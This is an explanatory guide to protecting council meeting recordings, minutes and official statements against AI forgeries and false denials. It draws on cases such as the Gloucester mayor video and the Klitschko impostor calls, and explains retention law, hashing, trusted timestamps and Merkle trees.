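# Authenticating public meeting records and official media against synthetic forgeries

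## What has to be protected, and from what

Authenticating a public record means showing that a recording, a set of minutes or a notice is what the person offering it says it is. Clerks and courts have long done this with seals, certified copies and the testimony of whoever kept the file. Synthetic media (images, audio, video or text made or materially altered with AI) strains those methods in two ways. Anyone can now cheaply imitate a mayor's face or a council's letterhead. And because most people know this, anyone who dislikes a genuine recording can call it a fake.

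A local government needs to protect recordings of its meetings, minutes, statements by its officials (on video, in a post, in a press release), and documents such as notices and permits. The official record is the version of an event or decision that the law or the public body treats as authoritative, and it is often not the version people watch. In the west of England, Gloucester City Council's *Webcasting Protocol* reserves that status for the minutes and agendas, and the film on the council's YouTube channel does not replace them. But few residents read minutes, and clips get shared, so forgers have more reason to imitate a clip.

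### The Gloucester video

One of the clearest recent cases also comes from Gloucester. In December 2025 the city council needed an emergency government loan of between £12.5 million and £17.5 million to avoid effective bankruptcy, and opposition councillors wanted a public meeting about it before Christmas. Councillor Alastair Chambers used AI to make a video in which the mayor, Ashley Bowkett, appears to say that he will not allow councillors to investigate the "missing £8m", and then laughs. In January 2026, *Mayor hits back after fake AI video* (Eichler, 2026) set out both men's accounts in the national trade press.

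Bowkett said the video and other online material had led a fair number of people to believe he had refused a public debate. He said this was untrue and that his written correspondence with the leaders of the council's political groups contradicted it. The Western Daily Press' *Mayor explains change of heart* (2025) reported that he had already said before Christmas that he had never refused a meeting, but had preferred a later date to give councillors more time with the figures.

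When challenged, Chambers acknowledged that the clip was not a recording. He said the mayor had refused by email, where the public could not see it, and that he had used AI "to recreate the mayor's refusal". He also said the video worked, because the mayor approved the meeting within hours of it appearing online.

The council held the meeting on 18 December, and Gloucester City Council's *Agenda* (2025) includes a notice that the council would record it for live broadcast. It is hard to tell whether the video had anything to do with the decision to hold the meeting. Morgan (2025), in *Special meeting on Gloucester's financial crisis called*, reported that Labour, Conservative and independent leaders had all been pressing for one, and Bowkett himself said he agreed because of "significant pressure from some councillors". Chambers's claim rests on timing alone. But he was not the only one who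 thought the mayor had refused, as the Labour leader, Terry Pullen, also said that his first request was turned down.

So the video conflated two disputes. The first was whether the mayor said those words on camera; he did not, and Chambers does not say he did. The second was whether the mayor refused a meeting or only proposed a later one. That depends on emails, and no test of the video could settle it. Publishing the emails would have helped either man more than any video forensics.

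### Six threats

The Gloucester clip is an example of the first threat below. The other five need different defences.

1. Someone invents a clip outright. In York, in the north of England, a fake video showed the council's deputy leader, Pete Kilbane, handing cash to men in balaclavas, as Winson reported for the news site *Local Government Lawyer*.
2. Someone edits a genuine clip. The mayor of Columbia, Missouri, Barbara Buffaloe, warned residents about an AI-generated video built from one she had really made, according to Hauswirth, in *Columbia Mayor Buffaloe informing residents about AI-generated video*.
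3. An impostor joins a live meeting. Imagine a caller with a cloned voice who speaks at a remote planning hearing as the applicant's engineer.
4. An insider alters the master file, which is the first complete recording saved from the recording system. Imagine a technician who cuts forty seconds from a debate before anyone else has a copy.
5. Someone forges a document and puts the council's seal or crest on it. An image of a supposed City of York Council statement, which called flag displays racist and exclusionary, spread widely in the summer of 2026.
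6. Someone makes a false denial, which means calling a genuine record fake. Imagine a councillor whose insult the chamber microphones picked up, and who blames AI.

The impostor, the insider and the denier in this list are hypothetical. A shortage of published cases of insider tampering is only weak evidence that it is rare, because a competent alteration by someone with access leaves no signs for outsiders to notice.

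York has had to deal with both invented clips and forged documents. Kilbane received police advice to step up security at his home, Winson wrote, citing the BBC. The council said that the people producing the material meant to mislead, and that a steady stream of it could leave residents unsure which information about services to trust. It was considering legal options, including its intellectual property rights. Local Government Lawyer reported that councillors in Stockton, in north-east England, agreed in July 2026 to review their code of conduct to cover emerging technologies and "any form of image alteration".

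The flag statement shows how difficult it is to rebut a forged document. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *No evidence that viral image supposedly showing York council statement on flags* (2026) more than six weeks after one of the earliest copies appeared. The crest on the image did not resemble the real one, the council said it had never published the wording, and one early poster conceded that the image was fake but called it "a legitimate talking point". Full Fact still concluded only that there was "no evidence" for the statement, because it is hard to prove that a large organisation has never used a particular form of words anywhere. A council that keeps a complete public register of its statements could get closer to proving this.

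Criminals also use forged documents to steal money directly. The FBI's *Criminals Impersonating City and County Officials in Phishing Emails* (2026) warns that they find people with open land-use applications and pose as planning officials to demand permit fees. They use real details from public permit files to make the demands look official. The City of Minneapolis' *Phishing campaign about permits hits Minneapolis* (2026) reports at least 15 such emails in a year to people with active applications there, though planning officials knew of nobody who had paid.

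### How worried councils are

The fullest figures for England come from *State of the Sector* (2025), a survey by the Local Government Association, the councils' national membership body. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the association invited heads of IT, or other senior officers responsible for AI, at all 317 English councils to take part. The results cover 104 councils (33 per cent). The association had run the same survey with 74 councils in early 2024, and it reused those answers where councils did not update them. Its percentages imply that it did so for about 31 of the 104.

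Of these councils, 69 per cent rated deepfake disinformation a great or moderate risk, second only to cyber security at 83 per cent. Another 16 per cent rated it a small risk or none. The Local Government Association's *LGA launches new videos to help councils combat rising risks from deepfakes*, an announcement of training for councillors and officers, reports that a third of all respondents saw a risk "to a great extent" and 37 per cent saw a moderate one.

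Only 15 per cent of councils, about sixteen, said they were actively seeking to mitigate the deepfake risk, compared with 29 per cent for cyber security and 26 per cent for reputation and resident trust. The share of councils that rated the reputation and trust risk great or moderate (68 per cent) was almost the same as the share that rated the deepfake risk that way.

The association warns that the results may not represent councils in general. Most respondents run IT, so the survey leaves out much of what clerks and communications staff would know. It covered worry rather than incidents, and the answers predate the Gloucester video. The gap between worry and action is probably the more reliable finding, because both figures come from the same people answering the same question.

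Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reported a survey in which 30 per cent of voters said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician before the May 2026 local elections. The figure covers only items that voters recognised, or thought they recognised, as AI-generated, so it would miss the most convincing fakes. It would also include AI-made material that was never meant to deceive anyone.

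### Integrity, provenance, authenticity and truth

People who argue about a suspect recording often mean different things by "real", and four separate properties are worth keeping apart.

Integrity means that a file has not changed since some earlier moment. A file can lose integrity for innocent reasons, as when a council compresses, captions or redacts the master file to make an access copy for the public.

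Provenance means who made a file and who has handled it since. Recordings can circulate for a long time without known provenance. A recorded call with Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass had drawn millions of views online before the man who says he recorded it gave his name, according to Fox LA's *Recorded call with LA Mayor Karen Bass resurfaces as dispute grows*.

Authenticity means that an item is what someone claims it to be, so it depends on the claim as much as on the file. Full Fact's *Video shows community gathering not ‘UK city council meeting’* examines a clip of men eating at long tables, which people shared as a meeting of British city councillors. The clip is authentic as film of an Indian Gujarati community event in Blackburn, but not as film of a council meeting. A false caption was enough to misrepresent it, without any use of AI. Similarly, the Gloucester video is an authentic example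 of a councillor's political stunt but a false recording of the mayor.

A record is true if what it conveys is correct. The same financial row in Gloucester provides a second example. In July 2025 the council reported an estimated overspend of £262,000 for the 2024–25 financial year. By December, with the year's transactions closed, the figure was £4.3 million, about sixteen times as much. Suppose a resident downloads the July report from the council's website and it exactly matches the file first published. The report has integrity and clear provenance, and it is authentic because it really is the council's July report. Its overspend figure is still badly wrong. The figure was an estimate, but councillors had nothing better to go on. A stronger guarantee of the report's origin would only have made the wrong number look more reliable.

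A fake can also convey something partly true. If Chambers and Pullen are right that the mayor at first refused, the fake video did this, but it still isn't a record of anything the mayor said.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Three technical tools turn up in almost every proposal for protecting digital records. Each does a narrower job than its name suggests.

A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one second of sound or one comma gives a different one. A clerk who saves the master file's hash on the night of the meeting can compute it again a year later to see whether the file has changed, which archivists call a fixity check. The hash does not show who made the file. The check also fails if the person who alters the recording can replace the saved hash, so the hash should be kept where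 that person cannot reach it. An access copy, such as the YouTube version, has its own hash, so a mismatch with the master file is not evidence of tampering.

To sign a file digitally, the signer uses software and a secret code, called the private key, to produce a signature for that particular file. The signer also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that it has not changed since. A printed crest gives much weaker protection, because a forger with one genuine letter can copy the crest onto any other, whereas a signature copied onto another file fails the check. The weak point is the private key, because anyone who steals it can sign as the council.

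That leaves the question of whose key it is, since anybody can create a key and call it Gloucester City Council's. A certificate deals with this. An issuer checks who the organisation is and then signs a statement that this key belongs to it, much as a passport office vouches that a name goes with a face. A member of the public still has to trust the issuer, and in practice checking tools do this for them with a trust list, which is the list of issuers whose certificates the tool accepts. (A clerk's certificate on a certified copy is a different thing, a formal statement that the copy is correct.)

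A missing signature is harder to interpret than a bad one. If York signed every statement and residents knew it, an unsigned statement about flags would look suspicious, but if it signed only some, a missing signature would mean very little.

### Three kinds of protection

Each of these tools belongs to one of three kinds of protection, for different people with different questions. The law of evidence guides a judge in deciding whether the proponent (the party offering the item) has shown enough for the court to treat it as what the proponent says it is. Custody practice lets the records officer say who has held the file since the meeting, when, and what they did to it. Cryptographic provenance (hashes, signatures and certificates) lets anyone with the file and the right software check whether it has changed since someone signed it, and whose key they used.

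Custody of the recording is the main protection against an insider. Gloucester's protocol lets senior officers edit a webcast on legal or safety grounds, but the council keeps a full unedited copy and publishes a log of each decision with the reason. This is sensible for edits that officers declare, but an undeclared edit would not appear in the log. Detecting one requires a hash stored out of the editor's reach, or a second copy.

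Signatures help most with edited clips and forged documents, if people check them. They help much less with a clip like the one of Kilbane, because there is no original to compare it with and the forger never claimed it was signed. The council can only say that the clip is false and explain how it knows. Rules of evidence, applied by a judge, constrain false denials in court but not on social media. The best defence against an impostor in a live meeting is probably for the clerk to ring the speaker back on a number already on file before letting them speak.

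## Decide which version is official and how long to keep it

A clerk can protect a record only after deciding which version is official. A council meeting usually produces both minutes and a recording, and the law often requires only the minutes.

*Opinion No. 80-1006*, from the California attorney general's office (Deukmejian and Winkler, 1981), addressed city clerks who taped council meetings to help them write the minutes. It found no statute that required a city to tape its meetings. The clerk had to keep "an accurate record of the proceeding", but minutes that gave the substance were enough. The tape was still a public record, so anyone could listen to it on the city's equipment and take a copy, but nobody could require the clerk to transcribe it.

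The general statute on city records, as the opinion quotes it, gave cities no power to destroy minutes of any age, or any other record less than two years old. But a tape that the clerk made and kept only to prepare the minutes did not count as a record for this purpose, and the clerk could destroy it at any time.

Indiana also keeps the decision separate from the video. Many local bodies there have had to live-stream their meetings since July 2025, but under the Indiana General Assembly's *HEA 1306* (2024), a technical failure in the stream or recording does not affect the validity of their decisions. California is stricter when members take part remotely under the alternative rules in its open-meetings law, reprinted in San Bernardino County's *Ralph M. Brown Act*. If the public broadcast of such a meeting drops out, the body must stop acting on its agenda until the broadcast returns. People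 can challenge anything it decides in the meantime, and the recording, or the gap in it, would be good evidence of whether the vote was valid.

### When minutes and recording disagree

Many apparent conflicts between the minutes and the recording are only omissions. Minutes are summaries, so leaving out a heated exchange is not an error. A real conflict concerns the decision itself. For example, the minutes might give a vote as 4–3 in favour when the recording has it 4–3 against, or a planning condition might apply "before construction" in one and "before occupation" in the other.

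Deukmejian and Winkler did not deal with this situation. But the duty they described is to keep an accurate record, and a council that approves a mistake in its minutes has made the mistake official without making it accurate. The safest course is for the clerk to stop any deletion of the recording and tell the city attorney before anyone acts on the disputed decision. The council can then vote at a public meeting to correct the minutes, keeping the earlier text visible. A clerk who quietly fixes the file, even correctly, leaves the same traces as a dishonest insider. (Whether a court would admit the minutes, and what weight it would give them, is a separate question.)

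California law makes the comparison easier. A body must publicly report how each member voted or abstained, and must vote by roll call when members take part by teleconference. The recording of such a meeting should therefore include each member's name and vote, spoken aloud.

Minutes are much less useful against forgery because they leave out most of what people said. To refute a fake clip of a councillor saying something outrageous in debate, the council needs the recording, which it may not have for long.

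### How long the recording lasts

The Brown Act lets the public inspect any recording of an open meeting that a local agency makes "for whatever purpose". The recording "may be erased or destroyed 30 days after the recording", despite the two-year rule for city records. This wording took effect on 1 January 2026 under an amending act, SB 707, as Counsel Stack's *California § 54953.5* notes. The earlier text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025), had the same 30-day period but covered "any audio or video recording" rather than "any recording". It is unclear how much the wider wording adds.

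The words "for whatever purpose" matter more because they appear to cover a tape that a clerk makes only to help with the minutes. A California clerk should therefore keep such a tape for at least 30 days and not rely on the 1981 advice that clerks can discard it at any time.

The act also permits, but does not require, deleting recordings after thirty days. It lets a council adopt rules that give the public more access than the minimum, and lets an elected council impose those rules on the boards it appoints. A city can therefore choose to keep recordings for years.

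Indiana's period is longer. Once more than ninety days have passed since the meeting, "the public agency may destroy the transmission or recording". An earlier version of the bill set the period at three years, but an amendment changed it to ninety days. According to The B Square's *Live-streamed govt meetings now required by Indiana law*, the law covers city and town councils, county commissioners and elected school boards, among others. A clerk who reads only this statute could still delete a recording too early. The state archives' *Live Streaming and Records Management* warns that a recording may also be a public record under the retention schedules, and tells agencies to follow whichever period is longest.

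### A forgery on day 45

Suppose a California city deletes recordings as soon as the law allows.

- Day 0 (1 September 2026): the council votes 4–3 to rezone a site for a developer.
- Day 14: the council approves the minutes, which record the motion and the names on each side.
- Day 31: the city's software deletes the recording, lawfully.
- Day 45 (16 October): a twenty-second clip spreads online. In it, a councillor who voted yes tells the chamber that the developer has "looked after" her.

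She denies saying it. The minutes prove that she was there and how she voted, which if anything helps the forger. Her colleagues can say what they remember. A resident may have a recording, since the Brown Act gives anyone at an open meeting the right to make one, but it may cover only part of the evening, and the city cannot vouch for it. If the clerk saved the master file's hash before the deletion, it helps only if someone has an exact copy of the file. The city can say only that it has no evidence she said it, which is about as much as Full Fact could establish about the fake York statement on flags.

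The same gap would help a councillor who falsely blamed AI. If the clip were a genuine recording from a resident's phone, the city would have nothing to contradict her with. Although the deletion was lawful, some residents will assume the city deleted the recording because of what was on it.

Under Indiana's statute, the city could not destroy the recording until day 91, so it would still exist on day 45. But the retention period is public, so a patient forger can wait for it to end.

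Storage is a weak reason for deleting so soon. At five megabits per second, a reasonable rate for high-definition video, a three-hour meeting takes up about 6.75 gigabytes. Two meetings a month for four years come to about 650 gigabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Staff time is a stronger reason, because a longer archive takes longer to search when someone makes a records request. Even so, a full term of office seems a sensible minimum, since a damaging clip is probably most useful to an opponent when the member stands again. Whatever period the council chooses, the clerk should suspend deletion as soon as a complaint, lawsuit or suspicious clip concerns the meeting, and record this in the custody log.

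### AI in the council's own records

Even if a council keeps its recording, running AI tools on it can damage the record. The most useful terms for describing this come from the Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI), a group of American federal agencies that sets technical guidelines for digitised collections. Its *TCR4CAP* (2026), released for public comment on 26 August, defines three.

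AI-assisted means that AI supports a process that a person directs, without intentionally creating, removing, replacing or substantially altering meaningful content. The draft's examples include noise reduction and help with transcription. AI-modified means that AI materially changes existing content but the result still derives substantially from a source, such as when AI removes an object from a photograph or reconstructs missing audio. AI-generated means that AI produces all or a substantial part of the meaningful content from prompts, data or other inputs, such as when a language model drafts an article.

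FADGI wrote this guidance for libraries, archives and museums, and lets each institution decide whether the three-way distinction is useful. It doesn't bind councils, but applied to a council's own output, it suggests roughly the following.

| What the council makes | Category | Label | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access copy with less background noise | AI-assisted | A line in the video's description | The untouched master file |
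| Automatic captions | AI-assisted | "Automatic captions, may contain errors" | The caption file, as long as the recording |
| Transcript | AI-assisted | Who checked it against the recording, and when | Raw and corrected versions, as long as the recording |
| Minutes that AI drafted | AI-generated | "AI draft" until a person has checked it, then a note of the tool | The draft until approval, and the log with the minutes |
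| Translated voice | AI-modified | A notice on screen throughout, and a spoken one at the start | The original speech and the translated script |

Some of these cases are hard to classify. Noise removal is no longer just assistance if the software also removes a quiet interjection from the public benches. If the microphones cut out for ten seconds, the clerk should leave the gap, because a tool that fills it would add speech that was not recorded. Minutes that a model drafts from a transcript have a source, so someone could argue for "AI-modified", but the stricter label is better because the model chooses what to include.

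The definitions handle transcripts poorly because they depend on whether AI *intentionally* alters content, so a transcript with an invented sentence still counts as AI-assisted. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* cites an Associated Press report about a University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings, who found invented text in eight of every ten AI transcriptions he inspected. That report dates from 2024 and newer tools probably do better, but one false sentence under a councillor's name is enough to cause trouble. The table therefore calls for a label on captions and transcripts even though they fall in the mildest category.

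Records authorities mostly advise that a person review AI-generated minutes. The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) tells agencies not to circulate automated notes as minutes until a person has checked them, and to put a notice on documents they make with AI. It warns that the software can make mistakes when several people speak at once, as they tend to in the most contested parts of a council meeting. Indiana's state records agency accepts AI notetakers on its guidance page if the agency using the tool turned it on itself and commits to reviewing and keeping the notes. This is milder than The B Square's headline, which reported that the records agency advised a ban.

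Meeting software can also create AI records that nobody wanted. In MRSC's *PRA 2025*, Sarah Doar, a legal consultant who advises Washington State's local governments, describes a two-person Microsoft Teams meeting that an AI "Facilitator" joined uninvited. She turned it off at once, but it had already transcribed the opening and sent both people a link and a summary. Clerks should check the software's settings after every update, because an unwanted transcript may be a second public record of the meeting alongside the minutes.

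Since 1 July 2026, California has required larger public bodies, including the councils of cities with 30,000 or more people, to translate their agendas into widely spoken local languages. They can use a digital translation service, and nobody can sue them over translation errors. They must also turn on automatic captions if their video platform has them, but the law does not require them to interpret the meeting itself. A council that chooses to interpret with AI should use a plainly artificial voice, because cloning the speaker's voice would mean publishing synthetic video of its own mayor and teaching residents to accept it.

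As for drafts and logs, the UNC School of Government's reading of North Carolina law is that both prompts and outputs are public records when staff use AI for public business. Staff may often destroy drafts after approval of the final version, if the drafts are no longer needed to support it. Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* takes a similar line. Cities can delete throwaway prompts once they have served their purpose, should keep working drafts until the final version, and should keep any AI analysis that informed a decision as long as the record of that decision. It also suggests a minimum log:

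- the tool and its version
- the date, the department and the purpose
- the official document that used the output
- the person who reviewed and approved it
- whether any confidential data went in

The league notes that some vendors automatically delete chat logs after 30 days, which a city has to fix in the contract. For minutes, a city should also keep each recording at least as long as its transcript, because nobody can check the transcript without the recording.

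### When the official account posts the fake

Labels and logs depend on the public body wanting its record to be accurate. On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a photograph on X in which Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota civil rights lawyer, appeared to be sobbing. Federal agents had arrested her over a protest in a church. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) established that the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted the same picture about half an hour earlier, and that Levy Armstrong's face was calm in that version. The altered version was highly realistic and had no watermark or other sign of editing, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. When reporters asked about it, the White House pointed them to a post by a spokesman, Kaelan Dorr, that included the line "The memes will continue." Khaleej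 Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) called this an indirect acknowledgement.

The reply treats the picture as a joke, but the account's earlier AI images had mostly been cartoonish. Fortune (2026) reported that this realistic one raised new alarm about blurring the line between real and fake. If AI made the change, which is likely but not certain, the picture is clearly AI-modified content in FADGI's terms. Google's tool for detecting the hidden marks that its AI products leave in images first flagged the picture, but a later test rated it authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy.

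Noem's post and a video shot by Levy Armstrong's husband settled the matter without any detector. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reported that the video runs for more than seven minutes and that Levy Armstrong never appears to cry in it. In the same video, an agent filming her on a phone promises that the footage is "not going to be on Twitter". A digital signature would not have helped, because the White House could have signed the altered picture and the signature would have passed every check.

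Lawyers disagreed about the consequences in court. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence attorney, told The Intercept that the picture could prejudice her case and that he would try to use it as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, did not expect a dismissal or any meaningful sanction.

The lesson for local governments is to ban altered realistic images of real people from official accounts, even as jokes. The right to record also matters, because the public's own recordings are its main check on a council that edits its footage. California's act lets anyone record an open meeting unless the council reasonably finds that the recording persistently disrupts it.

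### Does publishing footage help forgers?

A public body might prefer to publish less footage if forgers can use it to harm the people shown. The American federal judiciary made this argument in June 2026, when Robert Conrad, secretary of its policymaking body, the Judicial Conference, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee opposing two bills on courtroom cameras. He wrote that fake proceedings "could create serious and irreparable reputational harm to witnesses", inflame threats against judges and help criminals commit fraud. ABA Journal's *Federal judiciary raises concerns over deepfakes when opposing courtroom cameras* reports that he also raised older objections about fair trials, privacy and cost. Bublé's (2026) *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that the committee still advanced both bills on 18 June.

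Forgers do sometimes use official footage. The fake of the mayor of Columbia, Missouri, started from a real video she had made. But forgers who want to imitate a mayor or a senior judge can usually find speeches and interviews elsewhere, so one more recording helps them little. Conrad's argument is strongest for a witness, or for a resident who speaks once at a planning hearing and has no other video online, because a recording of them helps a forger far more.

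A camera ban also gives courts a quick way to rebut fake trial videos, because if no video of a trial can exist, any video of it is false. But this protects only proceedings that nobody films, and it doesn't help courts detect a forged transcript or order.

Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for the bills, says that the highest courts of all 50 states allow video. If published footage led to damaging forgeries on any scale, state courts should have examples by now, but the passages of Conrad's letter that the ABA Journal quotes describe only what "could" happen. Fix the Court does not answer the deepfake point directly. It argues that judges can be trusted to decide for themselves and can tell camera operators not to film jurors or witnesses.

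The case for openness predates concern about deepfakes. *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Cameras at Supreme Court* (Funk, 2026) quotes Senator Dick Durbin's hope that more Americans will "finally see arguments and decisions" that affect them for generations. A full public recording also helps people detect forgeries, a benefit the judiciary leaves out of its argument. Anyone can compare a suspicious clip with the recording, including reporters and opponents who would not take the institution's word.

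An official recording can help expose forgeries only if the council keeps it. If a council streams a meeting and deletes the recording after 30 days, forgers can still use copies of the stream, but the council no longer has the original to compare with a fake. It would do better to keep the whole recording for years and find other ways to protect members of the public who speak, such as filming the public lectern in a wide shot instead of a close-up.

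## Record the meeting and make later changes detectable

A council's recording helps against a forgery years later only if the council can show that nobody has changed the file. Most of the work happens on the night of the meeting, and the order of the steps matters because each one protects only what exists when the clerk carries it out.

1. Confirm who the remote speakers are.
2. Record to a device that the council controls.
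3. Export the master file without converting it.
4. Compute the file's hash.
5. Get a trusted timestamp, which is a third party's signed statement that the hash existed at a given time.
6. Publish the hash where the council cannot quietly change it.

The last five steps would work just as well on a recording of an impostor, so the procedure has to start by checking the identity of anyone who joins remotely.

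### Check remote speakers before they speak

In June 2022 someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, held video calls with the mayors of several European cities. *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* (Meyer, 2022) places the Vienna call on a Wednesday and the Berlin and Madrid calls two days later. The mayor of Budapest also had a call, and Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022) adds Warsaw to the list.

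Berlin had planned its call days in advance. According to DW's *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (2022), the first 15 minutes were unremarkable, and Mayor Franziska Giffey's spokeswoman said the caller "looked exactly like Vitali Klitschko". Giffey grew suspicious when he complained about Ukrainians claiming benefits in Berlin, wanted help sending young men back to fight, and finally asked for advice on hosting a gay pride event in wartime Kyiv. After the call, Ukraine's ambassador confirmed that Giffey had not spoken to Klitschko. The mayor of Madrid broke off his call after a few minutes. Vienna's mayor, Michael Ludwig, noticed nothing and announced the conversation in a tweet and a press release with photographs, so a genuine official statement misidentified the caller.

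It is doubtful whether the impostor used AI. Giffey's office said the caller was apparently a deepfake, and the mayor of Budapest blamed "professional deepfake technology". But Daniel Laufer, an investigative journalist, found that five published images of the call matched frames from a real interview Klitschko gave in April, down to the facial expressions and the background. He also saw none of the glitches that face-generating software tends to leave around a moving head, and suggested that the impostor had cut up the interview beforehand and played the pieces live. Florian Gallwitz, a computer science professor, agreed that it was not a proper deepfake. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it also traced the footage to a real interview, but said the lip movements were matched in real time to what the impostor was saying. The matching frames support Laufer's account, though five still images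 cannot rule out altered lips elsewhere in the call. Human Rights Watch noted that two Russian comedians later claimed responsibility.

The caller had asked to speak Russian through an interpreter, although the real Klitschko lived in Germany for years and speaks German. The interpreter may have helped the deception, because people listening to an interpreter have less reason to notice that a speaker's lips don't match his words.

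How the impostor made the picture hardly matters to a clerk. The invitations to Budapest and Madrid came from a spoofed email address, and a phone call to Kyiv's city hall, using a number from an independent source, would probably have exposed him. Watching the screen for glitches would have been a much worse check, and it gets worse as the software improves.

The more the council will rely on a speaker's identity, the more carefully the clerk should check it. Members voting remotely, applicants and expert witnesses all justify a phone call before the meeting to confirm who they are. The clerk should take the number from the staff directory or the original application, because an impostor can put any number in an email. If the speaker drops out and rejoins, the clerk should check again. The log needs only the speaker's name, the number called, the time and who made the call.

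Residents who speak during public comment usually don't need their identity verified, because the council rarely acts on who they are. Demanding identification may also deter people from speaking or breach open-meetings law. The minutes can say "a caller who gave her name as", followed by the name, which will still be accurate if she turns out to be someone else.

### Record, then export without converting

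If the only recording is in a meeting platform's cloud, the vendor controls its format, who can open it and when it is deleted. A recorder in the chamber that captures the sound desk, the cameras and the remote feed avoids this. The cloud recording is then a useful second copy, because an insider who can alter the local one may not be able to reach it.

The clerk should check the recorder's clock, start recording before the chair opens the meeting, and leave the recorder running through breaks. If the council has to stop recording for a closed session, the chair should say the time aloud just before the recording stops and just after it restarts, because an unexplained gap looks like an edit.

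Exporting can accidentally damage the master file because some software compresses the video again or writes a new date into the file. To check, the clerk can export the same recording twice and compare the hashes. If they differ, the software is changing something, and the clerk should copy the original file straight off the device instead.

### What SHA-256 guarantees

The usual hash for this job is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Its value as evidence depends on how hard it is to find two files with the same hash, and an attacker could try to find them in two ways.

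An outsider, or an insider acting after the council has published the hash, has to produce a forged file with that hash. By brute force this takes about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. Someone who controls the file before it is hashed can instead vary two versions together until a pair has the same hash, which takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. At a billion trillion attempts a second, that would take around ten billion years.

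Cryptographers look for shortcuts by attacking weakened versions of SHA-256, which scrambles each block of data in 64 steps. Mendel, Nad and Schläffer produced collisions for a 27-step version in *Finding SHA-2 Characteristics*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 38 steps in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, but that attack requires about 2<sup>104</sup> operations, which is still far out of reach. (The 39 in the title refers to a related function, SHA-512.) Their 36-step attack takes only about 2<sup>58</sup> operations, which they consider practical. The margin has shrunk, but the best of these attacks is still 26 steps short of the full function.

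A matching hash shows, for any practical purpose, that the file is the one the clerk hashed, but not what happened to the file before that. If a council meets on Tuesday, a technician cuts forty seconds from the debate on Wednesday, and the clerk computes the hash on Thursday, every later check will pass, and the council will present the hash as proof that the shortened recording is intact. This is the reason to compute the hash within minutes of the meeting. Repeating the check over the years is part of custody.

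### How a trusted timestamp works

If a clerk writes "hash computed at 21:50" in a log, readers have to trust the clerk. A timestamp from an outside authority removes most of that need. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, defines the standard method.

1. The clerk's software computes the hash of the master file.
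2. It sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash method, usually with a nonce, which is a large random number that the software uses only once. The recording itself never leaves the council.
3. The authority checks that it recognises the method and that the hash has the right length. It should refuse a method that it knows to be weak. The protocol forbids it to examine the hash in any other way.
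4. The authority builds a token that contains the hash, the time, a unique serial number and the nonce, and signs it with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
5. The clerk's software checks the signature, the authority's certificate, the hash and the nonce, and must reject the token if any of them is wrong. The nonce prevents an attacker from passing off an old response as a new one.
6. The clerk stores the token with the master file, and a copy of both somewhere else.

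The authority can also state how accurate its clock is. If the token gives 21:51:10 with an accuracy of one second, the authority created it between 21:51:09 and 21:51:11.

The token proves that the file existed by then. If the meeting closed at 21:40, an insider had about eleven minutes to alter the recording without leaving a mismatch, compared with two days in the Thursday example. The token does not prove who made the file, and the protocol bars the authority from naming the requester in it. A forger could get an equally valid timestamp for a fake, but it would show the date of the request. If someone claims to have recorded a clip in September and its timestamp is from October, there is at least reason to ask why they waited.

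Timestamps depend on signatures, and some signature methods have recently come into doubt. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said this was not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards agency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that the labs will not publish their methods. Two days before the announcement, Google said in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting website certificates from issuers whose keys use ECDSA P-256, a common signature method.

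Google's change applies to websites, not timestamps. But if someone could work out a timestamp authority's private key, they could sign tokens with any past date. A council choosing an authority now should ask which signature method it uses and when it will move to a post-quantum one. The council can protect old tokens by getting a new timestamp, from an authority with a stronger method, that covers both the recording's hash and the old token, but it has to do this while people still trust the old signature. Publishing the hash on paper also helps, because a printed page does not depend on anyone's key.

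### One published value for 720 segments

With a single hash of the whole file, anyone who wants to check ten seconds of a meeting needs the entire recording, and if the council redacts one sentence, the public can no longer check any of it. Hashing the recording in segments solves both problems.

A two-hour recording at 5 megabits a second contains 7,200 × 5 = 36,000 megabits, which is 4.5 gigabytes. Cut into ten-second segments, it makes 720 files of 6.25 megabytes each. The software hashes each segment, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and carries on until one value remains, called the root. With four segments the tree looks like this, where H means "the SHA-256 hash of":

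```
                R = H(P, Q)
              /             \
      P = H(a, b)         Q = H(c, d)
       /       \           /       \
  a = H(1)  b = H(2)   c = H(3)  d = H(4)
```

The council publishes only R. To let a reporter check segment 3, it gives her the segment and two hashes, d and P. She hashes the segment to get c, combines c with d to get Q, and combines P with Q. If the result equals R, the segment is identical to the third segment of the original recording. A changed segment would give a different c, and nobody can feasibly find false values of d and P that still lead to R.

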